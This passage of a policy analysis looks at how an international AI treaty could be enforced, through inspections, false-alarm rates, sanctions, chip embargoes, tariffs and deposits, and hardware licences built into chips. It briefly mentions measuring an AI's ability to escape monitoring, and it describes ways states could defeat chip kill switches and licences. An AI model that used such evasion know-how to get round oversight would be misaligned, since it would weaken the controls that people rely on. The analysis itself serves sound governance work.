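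Even small errors would matter. Cotra and Denain calculate that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then. At the faster rate, log-perplexity would fall through the whole window, from 0.7 to 0.68, in about seven weeks.

Better test design could solve some of this. Examiners could score models per character and use text written after the developer handed over the model. But a government could still submit a deliberately weakened copy, and it would not submit a secret model.

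Kaplan would rather combine several measures: overall capability, the ability to escape monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators would have access inside the companies. The combined measure would probably reflect the danger better than perplexity, but it would be even easier to dispute.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had unusually deep access to Anthropic when it studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic was cooperating, and said it made the redactions to avoid helping competitors. A Chinese or American government would have the same reason to withhold evidence, and several more.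 A high capability score could reasonably lead to an inspection or urgent talks, but it is too open to dispute to trigger a penalty by itself.

### Chips can be sealed, but weights can be copied

Inspectors can stop a compute violation while it is in progress. They can seal the racks, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from a single point. If the accusation is false, the owner loses some weeks of work but gets the chips back.

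A finished model is a file. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive and takes about 13 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit connection. Inspectors can watch officials delete a copy, but they cannot confirm that no other copy exists. Running the model also takes far fewer chips than training it. Sixteen H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, have just enough memory to hold the model, and they would be too small a cluster to detect by satellite.

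So a penalty for a model violation comes after the violator has most of the gain (G in the deterrence condition), and the violator keeps that gain while the penalty applies. The penalty may still deter the next violation, but it cannot restore the situation before this one, whereas switching off a half-finished training run largely can.

Public release of weights is a flawed trigger. Anyone can examine the evidence online, but a government can say that a thief or a disgruntled employee posted the file. The treaty could hold the government responsible regardless, which would encourage better security. However, China could then steal an American model and publish it anonymously to get the United States penalized, and the United States could do the same to China.

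A safer trigger for model violations would come earlier, while the weights are still in one place. Scher and Thiergart suggest security strong enough to keep the weights from leaving a data centre. A treaty could, for example, cap the data leaving a registered site at a gigabyte an hour, so that a terabyte would take six weeks to transfer. A broken seal on the network equipment could then trigger the penalty. Guards would also have to search people for drives.

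### How many alarms would be false?

In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want rules that reasonable experts would mostly apply in the same way. When in doubt, they would rather count harmless work as dangerous than dangerous work as harmless. This suits their aim of limiting how much compute companies spend on improving AI, but it is much less suitable for an automatic penalty on a country, because honest sites will greatly outnumber cheating ones.

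Cheating may well be rarer than in the earlier example of 20 cheats among 1,000 data centres. If only one of 200 sites is cheating, the same 90% detection rate and 5% false alarm rate would produce an expected 0.9 correct alarms and about 10 false ones (199 × 0.05), so only about one alarm in twelve would be real.

The effect on deterrence is even worse. Suppose the United States and China have 100 sites each, and any alarm triggers a single penalty against the whole country. An honest country escapes the penalty only if none of its 100 sites sets off a false alarm, which has a probability of 0.95^100, or 0.6%. An honest country therefore has a 99.4% chance of being penalized, and a cheating country has a 99.9% chance. Because cheating raises the risk by only 0.5 percentage points, the penalty does little to deter it.

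Suppose an alarm starts an inspection instead, and inspectors confirm 90% of the real violations they visit and wrongly confirm 1% of the false alarms. In the earlier condition, (p − q) × C > G, p is the cheating country's chance of a penalty and q is the honest country's.

| What starts the penalty | Share of flagged sites that are honest | Honest country's chance of a penalty | Cost needed to deter |
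|---|---|---|---|
| Any alarm | 92% | 99.4% | About 190 times the gain |
| An alarm that inspectors confirm | 11% | 5% | About 1.3 times the gain |

These numbers are invented and based on the assumption that alarms are independent. In practice, an honest site with an odd pattern of power use might set off an alarm every month until someone visited it. But the gap between the two rows is too large for moderate changes to close, so an automatic penalty should never follow directly from a satellite image or sensor reading.

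There would then be too few inspections to check every alarm. Each round of monitoring produces about 11 alarms, five or six per country. If the rounds were monthly, each country would face about 65 inspections a year, more than three times the 20 that MIRI's November draft allows. The parties could inspect only the largest sites, or use a monitoring system that raised fewer false alarms but missed more violations.

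### The case for penalising refusal

A rule that punishes refusing an inspection lets an honest government avoid the penalty after a false alarm by opening the building. A cheating government has to either let inspectors find the cluster or accept the penalty for keeping them out. Nobody has to prove what was inside a closed building, which no outsider could do.

Baker and colleagues note that under nuclear non-proliferation rules, others may presume that a state that refuses to cooperate is hiding a violation. They add that an AI agreement could make refusal itself a procedural violation. That would suit an automatic penalty better, because the accused state could dispute a presumption.

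Whoever can order an inspection under the treaty, the trigger for a penalty should be a short list of facts. For example, the penalty would apply unless, within 24 hours of a written request naming the building, inspectors had entered every room, counted the racks, read the power meter and sealed the network equipment. If the treaty required only "access", a government could let inspectors into only the lobby and claim to have complied.

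A serious objection is that governments that comply with the treaty also have secrets. An air base may hold code-breaking computers or weapons that the United States would never show to a Chinese inspector, and China could ask to see the base for that reason. If the government would rather accept the penalty than reveal the secret, it will refuse the inspection even though it has broken no limit.

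In some of these cases, the base could clear itself by letting inspectors measure its power supply from outside the fence, provided they could also rule out hidden generators and a second cable. An H100-equivalent needs about a kilowatt, including its share of cooling and other equipment, so a building that draws 200 kilowatts cannot be running more than about 200 of them. A base that used 12 megawatts for radar would still have to admit inspectors or accept the penalty.

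Refusing an inspection also cannot trigger a penalty at a site that nobody suspects. Inspectors may never ask to visit a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents in an ordinary warehouse, so the rule cannot cover much more than detection methods can uncover. Inspectors who do get in may arrive too late to find the model. With 24 hours' notice, a government has more than enough time to send the weights elsewhere, and the inspectors would find only the chips.

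The penalty for refusing an inspection must also be at least as heavy as the penalty for the worst violation the building could contain. Otherwise, any state that is cheating will refuse. For a site large enough to hold 100,000 H100-equivalents, the penalty would have to be severe enough to hurt a great power.

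## Could sanctions and chip export controls deter a great power?

If guards at a Chinese or American air base had indisputably kept inspectors out for 24 hours, other governments would have to penalize the refusal. Past embargoes on large states often did a lot of damage but rarely changed their security policies. Losing access to chips would hurt more than most embargoes, but it would take years to work and would hurt China much more than the United States. Many of the chip restrictions are also already in force, for reasons unrelated to a treaty.

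### The record of sanctions

Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007), in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, judged 204 uses of sanctions since the First World War and found that 34% at least partly succeeded. The rate was 51% when the goal was modest, such as freeing a prisoner. It fell to 31% for weakening a country's military and 21% for stopping a military adventure (four of only 19 cases).

Even these success rates may be too high. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), Robert Pape reviewed the 40 successes in an earlier edition of the same study and accepted only five. He concluded that force had settled 18 of the others. Daniel Drezner argued in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003) that counts of sanctions miss the best cases, because a threat that works never turns into a sanction. A treaty penalty also starts as a threat, which is some reason for optimism. But most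 of the cases involve a large country pressing a small one, and Hufbauer and colleagues found that friends give in more often than adversaries.

An American grain embargo failed to force the Soviet Union out of Afghanistan. President Jimmy Carter cancelled the sale of 17 million tonnes of grain to the Soviet Union in January 1980, after the invasion, but Argentina and other countries sold it much of what it needed. American farmers complained, and Ronald Reagan ended the embargo 15 months later with Soviet troops still in Afghanistan.

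The 1941 oil embargo cut off most of Japan's supply but failed to deter it. Japan bought about four fifths of its oil from the United States, and the British and Dutch cut off their supplies too. It had perhaps two years' worth in stock. Japanese leaders decided to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies before the stock ran down, and attacked Pearl Harbor that December. A government that can work out when it will run out of something vital has a reason to fight before then. Chips aren't used up the way oil is, so a chip embargo is weaker but probably also safer.

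### Russia since 2022

The sanctions on Russia are the largest recent test of sanctions against a great power. Governments had to impose them without the Security Council. They had threatened severe sanctions before the invasion of Ukraine, but the threat did not deter it.

The threat of sanctions may have failed to deter Russia partly because it did not expect the worst of them. Western governments froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves, almost half the total, and Lavrov said a month later that nobody predicting the sanctions could have imagined it. An unexpected penalty cannot deter, but if governments had announced this one a year earlier, Russia could have moved the money.

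Sanctions damaged Russia's economy, but slowly. The International Monetary Fund predicted in April 2022 that the economy would shrink by 8.5% that year. It shrank by 1% to 2%, then grew by about 4% in each of the next two years as the government spent heavily on the war. By 2025 growth had fallen to about 1%, and the central bank had held interest rates at 21% for months to control inflation.

Oil was the most important target, but sanctions on it took the longest to hurt Russia. In December 2022 the G7 countries capped the price of Russian oil at $60 a barrel by denying Western shipping and insurance to anyone who paid more. Russia bought old tankers and sold to China and India instead. The United States waited until October 2025 to sanction Russia's two largest oil companies. Russia's oil and gas tax revenue fell by about 24% in 2025, to roughly 8.5 trillion roubles, and in January 2026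 it was half that of a year earlier. Lower world prices and a stronger rouble caused some of the fall. Then the war with Iran pushed oil prices up, and in March the US Treasury temporarily let buyers take Russian oil already at sea, which suggests that even a determined coalition will relax a sanction that becomes too expensive at home.

Many restricted goods still reached Russia despite technology controls. The Kyiv School of Economics estimated that Russia's imports of goods useful on the battlefield in the first ten months of 2023 were only about 10% below their level before the invasion, though Russia paid more for them. AI chips also got through. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian drug company had shipped 1,111 advanced servers to Russia within five months. Each server of that type holds eight top AI chips, for a total of almost 9,000. At the rates given earlier, that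 many H100s could perform 10^25 FLOP in about a month.

After more than four years of sanctions, Russia was poorer than it would otherwise have been and still fighting. Its government valued winning so highly that, in the deterrence condition p × C > G, G exceeded even a large C. Sanctions on this scale might well deter a government from training a model slightly better than the treaty allows, but they would be unlikely to deter one that expected the model to decide the balance of power.

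### Where the chip supply narrows

A chip embargo targets what the violator needs for its next violation, and only a handful of companies would have to carry it out. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print the finest circuit patterns. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses them to make almost all of the world's most advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC also dominates the packaging step that joins a processor to its memory, and that no alternative comes close in scale. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make all the high-bandwidth memory.

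Koopmanschap and Barten think building a secret factory for leading AI chips is infeasible for now. They propose tracking every new chip from the factory to a monitored site and presuming that any transfer elsewhere is forbidden. In the worst case, governments could halt production.

Export controls restrict only new chips, so a great power that violated the treaty would keep the many it already has. China, for example, has on the order of a million H100-equivalents. A million could perform 10^25 FLOP in seven hours and more than 10^28 in a year, so even a complete embargo would not interrupt a forbidden training run on those chips.

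A country that could buy no new chips would lose its existing ones slowly. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faulty chips or chip memory interrupted the run 220 times in 54 days. If each fault had destroyed a chip, about 9% would have failed in a year. At that rate, the country would still have three quarters of its chips after three years and half of them after seven. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, as in the earlier example, they would more than make up for the losses, and the remaining chips could each year train a model 2.7 times as demanding as the year before.

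A chip embargo matters sooner if the violator's rival keeps adding compute. If the rival doubles its stock every year, a violator under embargo that starts level with it will have only about 9% as much compute after three years. But a treaty that limits AI would presumably prevent that doubling. The embargo would then take away most of the violator's future growth without leaving it behind the rival, unless the rival built more chips in response.

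A chip embargo comes far too late to stop a training run and somewhat too late to punish one. It would be more useful against a long violation, such as a secret programme that needs new and larger clusters every year.

### Smuggled and home-made chips

The American controls on chip sales to China, in force since October 2022, give some idea of how many chips would get through an embargo. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That middle estimate would be enough for seven hidden clusters of 20,000 chips each. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro with a scheme to divert American servers, alleging that the scheme involved about $2.5 billion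 in sales.

Some chips got past export controls because an intermediary ordered them from the manufacturer. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million processor dies that ended up with the Chinese company Huawei this way.

American officials now have to trace servers through resellers in several countries, often after the sale. A treaty that tracked chips from production, with their makers' cooperation, should do better. To improve current tracking, the US State Department announced in August 2026 a cargo-verification project called the Silicon Highway, starting in Panama, with an award of up to $50 million. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) found that the project's public listing gave its estimated total funding as $0.

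China also makes its own chips. It has no EUV machines, so its leading manufacturer, SMIC, prints the finest layers in several passes on older machines, which is slower and wastes more chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its best chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026.

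On paper, Huawei's 910C chip is about 80% as fast as an H100. If Huawei met its production target, two weeks of its output would be enough for a hidden cluster of 20,000 H100-equivalents. An embargo could still keep China from matching the millions of chips that American companies buy each year, partly because Chinese firms have struggled to make the memory these chips need. Banning spare parts and repairs for the chipmaking machines already in Chinese factories would probably cut output sooner than the existing ban on new machines.

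This leverage is shrinking. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype EUV machine, but that it had not yet produced working chips. The government was aiming for working chips in 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. A treaty that depends on a chip embargo against China would be strongest in its first few years.

### Who could cut off the United States?

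The United States looks vulnerable to chip export controls if judged by where its chips are made. TSMC makes nearly all of the leading AI chips for American companies, and South Korean companies make most of the memory. TSMC's Arizona plant cannot replace its plants in Taiwan. If Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands stopped supplying the United States, American companies would quickly run short of new chips.

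It is hard to imagine South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands joining a chip embargo against the United States. South Korea and Taiwan rely on American help against their neighbours, and the Netherlands relies on NATO. The Dutch company ASML also needs American parts, including the light sources for its EUV machines, which come from San Diego. China, meanwhile, would not sign a treaty that treated Taiwan as a state. The World Trade Organization admitted Taiwan in 2002 as a "separate customs territory", and an AI treaty could use the same formula to let Taiwan promise an embargo. But to keep that promise, Taiwan would have to act against the country that protects it.

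China would find it easier to frighten these suppliers than to win them over. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company in the Netherlands that makes cheap, simple chips for cars. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, which packages most of the company's chips. Honda had to cut production in North America, and in November the Dutch government suspended its order. Since a shortage of such cheap chips had this much effect, the Netherlands would want a lot of support before it imposed a full embargo on China. The League's 1935 promise to share the losses from sanctions would be worth reviving.

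### Rare earths as retaliation

China's export restrictions have taken effect faster than any chip embargo. Rare earths are 17 metals used in strong magnets and many electronic parts, and China refines more than 90% of the world's supply. In April 2025, two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven of them and for magnets that contain them. By May its magnet exports were about three quarters lower than a year before, and Ford closed its Chicago plant for a week for lack of magnets. In June the two governments agreed that China would speed up the licences, and the United States then lifted restrictions on chip design software that it had imposed weeks earlier.

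That October China expanded its controls to cover more elements and, for the first time, foreign products made with Chinese rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). The United States had long used the same method to control chips made abroad with American technology. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff, and three weeks later both sides backed down. China suspended the October controls for a year, and the United States suspended a new rule that would have extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms.

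These episodes are the best evidence of what would happen if the United States tried to punish China for breaking an AI treaty. China needed about ten weeks to get a concession on chip technology, whereas an American chip embargo would take years to have its full effect. If each country penalized the other, the United States would feel the pressure first. China's leverage should decline as other countries open mines and refineries, but that also takes years.

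China can still threaten to restrict rare earth exports. On 9 November 2026, a day before its suspension of new rare earth controls was due to end, it extended the suspension by only two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). A separate suspension, covering critical minerals and dual-use materials bound for the United States, now lasts until 27 January 2027, as Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026) reports. The licensing requirements of April 2025 have remained in force, and they cover dysprosium and terbium, which the best magnets need.

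The short extensions work like a snapback that China controls alone, without needing a council vote or help from allies. The October controls return on 10 January 2027 unless China acts.

### What is left to threaten?

A penalty can deter a state only if the state is not already suffering it. The United States has kept EUV machines and the best AI chips from China for years because of Chinese military power, not because of any AI treaty. Suppose losing all foreign chip technology would do China 100 units of harm, and existing controls already do 80. Under a treaty, the threat of losing the rest would then amount to only 20. The foreign chip technology China could still lose is mainly the H200 chips that it can still license but has been slow to order, chips it rents abroad, design software, and parts for older machines.

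To make the threat larger, the United States would have to relax its controls first. If it relaxed them enough to cut their cost to China from 80 to 40, China would have 60 to lose by cheating. But China would keep any chips delivered before a violation. It would probably be safest to deliver the chips in quarterly instalments, each to a monitored site. China would then always have the next delivery to lose, and the United States would never have sent many more chips than inspectors could see. A verified limit on military AI would also reduce the harm from selling the chips, which is part of the American reason for the controls. But the American side kept the controls out of the September talks, as Stanciuc reported.

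Two months later, on 15 November, the United States moved to coordinate its partners more closely by signing the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The declaration is part of Pax Silica, an American initiative begun in December 2025 to secure the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI.

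The San Francisco Declaration, as published by the State Department, does not name China. It commits the signatories to protect sensitive technologies and enforce their own national rules more strongly, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). It also proposes five working groups, including one on security and resilience. But it creates no automatic tariffs or trade bans and no treaty-like duties, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

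The ten first signatories of the November declaration have a large gap as a coalition for enforcing an AI treaty, because they include the home countries of all three memory makers but not the Netherlands, home of ASML, or Taiwan, home of TSMC. Evertiq's *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare* (2026) reports that the Netherlands had joined Pax Silica in June. InternetUA's *Дев’ять країн підписали угоду про захист технологій ШІ від Китаю* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that a US official expected the Netherlands to sign the declaration the following week, with Germany, Sweden and the European Commission.

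The pact could help enforce a treaty against China, because the suppliers would already have common lists of sensitive goods and their officials would know each other. It would be useless against the United States, which leads it. The pact could also weaken deterrence, because China gains nothing from respecting limits on AI if the members tighten their controls regardless. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, already describes the pact as an "exclusive small circle" that is blockading the AI supply chain. The members could change that impression by agreeing which controls they would lift in return for verified limits, and nothing in the November commitments prevents this.

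### Penalties that need fewer helpers

A deposit would avoid most of the coordination that sanctions require, because only its holder would have to act. Each great power would hand over money or gold when the treaty began, and lose it if inspectors confirmed a violation or the government refused them entry. The depositor could not move the money before breaking the treaty, as Russia might have done with its reserves. A deposit of $200 billion would be about 1% of China's annual output and a somewhat smaller share of America's. A 50% chance of losing it would deter violations worth up to $100 billion to the violator.

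It would be hard to find a holder for the deposit that would stand up to a great power. Most of Russia's frozen money in Europe is at Euroclear, a financial company in Brussels. When other European governments wanted to use it for a loan to Ukraine in 2025, Belgium resisted, partly because it feared lawsuits and Russian retaliation. That December, those governments borrowed €90 billion instead. A bank holding an American deposit would also worry that Washington could cut it off from the dollar. The treaty would need to guarantee in advance that the holder's losses would be covered.

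The European freeze used to expire every six months unless all 27 EU governments renewed it, so Hungary could threaten to release the money by refusing to renew. In December 2025 the EU switched to an emergency power that needed only a qualified majority and froze the reserves indefinitely. A treaty deposit should likewise stay frozen after a violation until the parties agree to release it. Freezing it at once but confiscating it only after an appeal would limit the damage from a false accusation.

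The parties could also withhold a benefit that the treaty itself provides, such as chips, research money or access to shared models. The United States tried this with North Korea. Under a 1994 agreement, North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for two nuclear power reactors and 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year. In October 2002, American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and the consortium that supplied the oil stopped deliveries within weeks. This didn't require a Security Council vote, so no country could veto it. But North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and announced in January that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The penalty was quick and easy to impose, but it removed North Korea's main reason to stay. A great power that can train its own models would miss the benefits even less, so the treaty would have to offer something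 that power can't make for itself, such as reliable information about its rival.

Tariffs need no help from other countries if each side writes them into its own law before anyone cheats, but it is hard to make them hurt both sides equally. In 2024 the United States imported about $439 billion of goods from China and sold it about $143 billion. If Chinese sellers absorbed all of an extra 25% duty, they would lose about $110 billion a year, or 0.6% of China's GDP. The same duty on American goods would cost at most $36 billion, or 0.1% of American GDP. China would need a duty of around 120% to do the same relative damage, and at that rate most of the trade would stop. A fair schedule would therefore let China respond with limits on mineral exports as well as tariffs.

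American law is another reason to settle the tariff early. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency powers act Trump had used for many of his tariffs did not authorise them. Congress could pass the treaty tariff when it approved the treaty, and have it take effect if inspectors reported a violation. A president who wanted to spare China would then have to persuade Congress to repeal it.

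## Could chips or AI systems refuse to take part in a violation?

Tariffs and deposits depend on officials to collect the money or refuse to return it. Several researchers propose building the penalty into AI chips instead, so that a chip stops working unless both great powers keep approving it. Others propose training AI agents to refuse instructions that break a treaty. Neither idea needs a council vote after a breach. But the chip locks are still at the design stage, and a determined government could get around both measures by using chips and software that the treaty doesn't cover.

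### How a chip licence works

A chip licence is a kind of temporary password, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains. It unlocks a set amount of computing work. Once the chip has done that work, it shuts down or slows until its operator gets a new licence. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, sets out a detailed design:

1. When the chip powers on, its allowance is zero, and it generates a random number.
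2. The operator sends this number to whoever issues licences.
3. The issuer uses a secret key to sign a licence that is valid only for that number, so the operator cannot reuse an old one.
4. The chip checks the signature and increases its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance. At zero, circuits that the chip needs for ordinary work stop.

Petrie would put thousands of copies of this check in every chip. Ten thousand copies would take up about 0.5% of an H100's area, and an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the circuits around them.

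A chip with a remote off switch runs until it receives a signal to stop, so a government could defeat the switch by unplugging the building from the internet. Disconnecting licensed chips would instead cut off their renewals, and they would soon stop.

If the treaty requires the accused state's consent to any punishment, that state can veto the use of an off switch. It cannot use a veto to keep its chips running under a licence, because the chips stop unless a decision to renew the licence is made and signed. Sanctions relief under snapback also needed a decision to continue.

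### What is ready in 2026

Of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four include kill switches and three include chip licences. The technology can't yet do what these proposals require. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates built-in off switches as plausible but says they need more research. Ansari calls approval by several governments speculative, because nobody has built a prototype or settled what happens when one signer fails to answer.

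Ansari cites an estimate that built-in controls of this kind would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If chip companies started in January 2027, the controls would reach most AI chips between mid-2032 and early 2035. A version in firmware, the low-level software on a chip, could come sooner. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes one, but Petrie warns that a skilled attacker with physical access to the chip might need to break only a single point.

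Location checks are much closer to use. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software monitors more than 100,000 data-centre chips. On 30 November Nvidia said it would require the software at "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) notes that Nvidia gave no start date and that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to show which country a chip is in, but not to distinguish a declared data centre from an air base 15 miles away.

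*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that the main obstacle is adoption, not feasibility, and suggests paying for pilot projects in places such as public health systems. Pilots would help, but they would show little about whether the locks could withstand a hostile government, because a hospital has no reason to attack its own chips.

### Whose signature should a licence need?

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes two opposite rules. Under the first, each bloc of states could disable much of the others' compute by withholding licences. Under the second, a chip could run on a licence from any one of several major states, so it would stop only if all of them withheld licences. A treaty could also add an international inspectorate as a third signer and require any two of the three signatures. The table shows how each rule would affect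 American chips.

| Signatures needed | If China's accusation is false | If the United States has cheated |
|---|---|---|
| American and Chinese | China can stop the chips anyway | China can stop the chips |
| Either one | The chips keep running | The chips keep running, because the United States renews them itself |
| Any two of American, Chinese and inspectorate | The chips keep running once the inspectorate signs | The chips stop, unless the inspectorate signs |

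Accepting either signature would bring back the violator's veto. Requiring both is the strictest rule. For example, suppose licences last seven days and the treaty forbids training runs above 10^25 FLOP.

In the false-alarm case, Chinese analysts mistake an American weather-forecasting centre with 20,000 H100-equivalents for a forbidden project, and China stops signing the centre's licences. The United States invites inspectors, who clear the centre three days later, and China resumes signing. If the centre had just renewed its licences, its chips keep running throughout. If the licences were due for renewal that day, the centre loses three days of work, worth about $3 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

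But nothing in the chips would make China resume. China could also stop signing for every American chip, and the United States would do the same to Chinese chips. Within a week, most AI services in both countries would be down. *International Security Applications* suggests building the chips to always allow small clusters, as well as models the authorities had already approved. A hospital could then keep using its diagnostic software while the two governments argued about training.

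In the real breach, the United States begins a forbidden training run on 20,000 licensed H100-equivalents at an air base. On day 4, guards turn inspectors away and China stops signing licences. The last licences expire by day 11, stopping the run at about 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP, three quarters of the limit. Under the snapback rule, a hidden cluster of the same size passed the limit on about day 15 and kept going. The United States would still have a partly trained model, though, and could finish training it on chips that needed no licence.

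Larger clusters need shorter licences. About 41,000 H100s can reach 10^25 FLOP in seven days, so a larger cluster could complete a forbidden run on a single seven-day licence. For 100,000 H100s, the licence would have to last less than three days. But Petrie would make licences last for days so that operators had time to restore a broken connection. With a very short licence, a cable fault would shut the cluster down.

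Joint renewal also has a more dangerous weakness. If the United States secretly learned to bypass the locks, it could refuse to sign for China's chips and shut down China's AI industry while its own kept running. *International Security Applications* describes a related danger in chips whose built-in rules can be changed only if all or most of the parties sign. A state that found a flaw could refuse to sign the repair. The paper concludes that this risk could make such agreements unacceptable to important states. It says an agreement based only on verification would probably be more stable, because the victim could abandon the limits as soon as it detected cheating.

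If an inspectorate were the third signer, it and China could renew China's chips without the United States. This is probably the best of the three rules, but it would put great pressure on the inspectorate's director. If either country left that post vacant, the chips would need both countries' signatures again.

### Chips that the licences would not control

The violator would have the locked chips in its own buildings. Petrie designed the locks mainly to resist a secret private project with about $1 billion to spend, and treats a government openly attacking its own chips as a harder case. The government's spies could also steal the rival's signing key and use it to issue unlimited licences. Ansari argues that the chips only need to reveal tampering, as the seals used by IAEA inspectors do. Inspectors would then have to visit and examine the chips. A government could refuse the visit, but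 its rival could respond by refusing to renew the licences.

Chips sold before the treaty are a larger gap. If 5% of the world's leading AI chips stayed outside the scheme, they would be enough for ten clusters of 100,000 chips each. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one kind of add-on security device in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. Baker and colleagues also think add-on devices could work, but warn that relying on security features inside the chips might require replacing insecure chips.

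Each power would also want to exempt the chips it makes. *International Security Applications* points out that a state that left the scheme by producing unlocked chips would do so gradually, which would give others time to react, though perhaps not much at Huawei's planned rate of production.

The armed forces would object most strongly, because their targeting computers could stop working a week into a war if the enemy stopped signing. The treaty could exempt a fixed number of military chips. But to keep a year-long run on them below 10^25 FLOP, the exemption would have to cover fewer than 800 H100s, far too few for a great power's military.

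### Chinese complaints and American bills

China has already objected to possible foreign control over its chips. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features, as well as claims that Nvidia's remote-shutdown technology was already mature, but it published no evidence of a backdoor. According to Export Compliance Daily (2025), Nvidia replied that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" and that such features would help hackers. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20.

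A treaty licence would at least be public, and each country could examine the design and take apart a sample of the chips, as Petrie recommends. China's deeper objection would remain if the United States could stop Chinese chips but China could not stop American ones, so the scheme would also have to cover chips in American data centres.

The American bills do not require chips to refuse to take part in a violation. In 2025 Representative Bill Foster was planning a bill that would track exported chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up, Reuters reported. The Chip Security Act, introduced that May with Foster among its sponsors, focuses on tracking. Its draft avoids mandatory kill switches and forbids features that could disable a chip without due process, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

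Companies could meet the tracking requirement through site inspections, their own declarations or location signals from the chips. The chip industry's trade association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in November, Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reported that, according to Foster, Nvidia staff had privately said they could track the chips.

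The Chip Security Act was close to passing in early December 2026. On 3 December Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add it and two other bills to the annual defence bill, a step that needed no other lawmaker's approval. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported the next day that leaders expected to release the text within days, though Congress still had to pass it.

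Of the other two bills, the AI Overwatch Act would ban for at least 18 months the sale to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines. Both would make a licence scheme harder to build, because China would have fewer new American chips that could carry a lock and more reason to make its own chips without one.

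### Putting large clusters in other countries

Governments could also put large clusters where their owners could not secretly misuse them, much as American planners in 1946 wanted to spread atomic plants across countries. For example, the treaty could require the United States and China to keep every cluster above 10,000 H100-equivalents in a third country. Companies would use the chips over the internet, and the host government would control the electricity.

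If inspectors reported a forbidden run, the host could cut the power. To continue the run, the owner would have to seize the site by force or take the chips home. A cluster of 100,000 H100s fills 12,500 eight-chip servers, which weigh about 1,600 tonnes. An American C-17 military transport would need more than 20 flights to carry them. Everyone would see the breach, and it would be much harder to excuse than delaying inspectors at a gate. Keeping any large cluster at home would also be a breach.

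Clusters this large can be built abroad. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, enough for about five million H100s. But the Emirates rely on American protection, so they might not cut the power to an American cluster. More neutral countries often lack the electricity. At a kilowatt each, the world's leading AI chips need about 20 gigawatts, roughly nine times what Iceland generates.

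Both powers would also worry about giving the host so much control. Its intelligence service could try to steal their models, and its next government might confiscate the chips. The powers could reduce the risk of confiscation by dividing their clusters among several hosts, but each additional host would give spies another place to try to steal models. Cutting the power also would not get back a finished model that a company had already copied out of the building.

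### AI agents that follow a treaty

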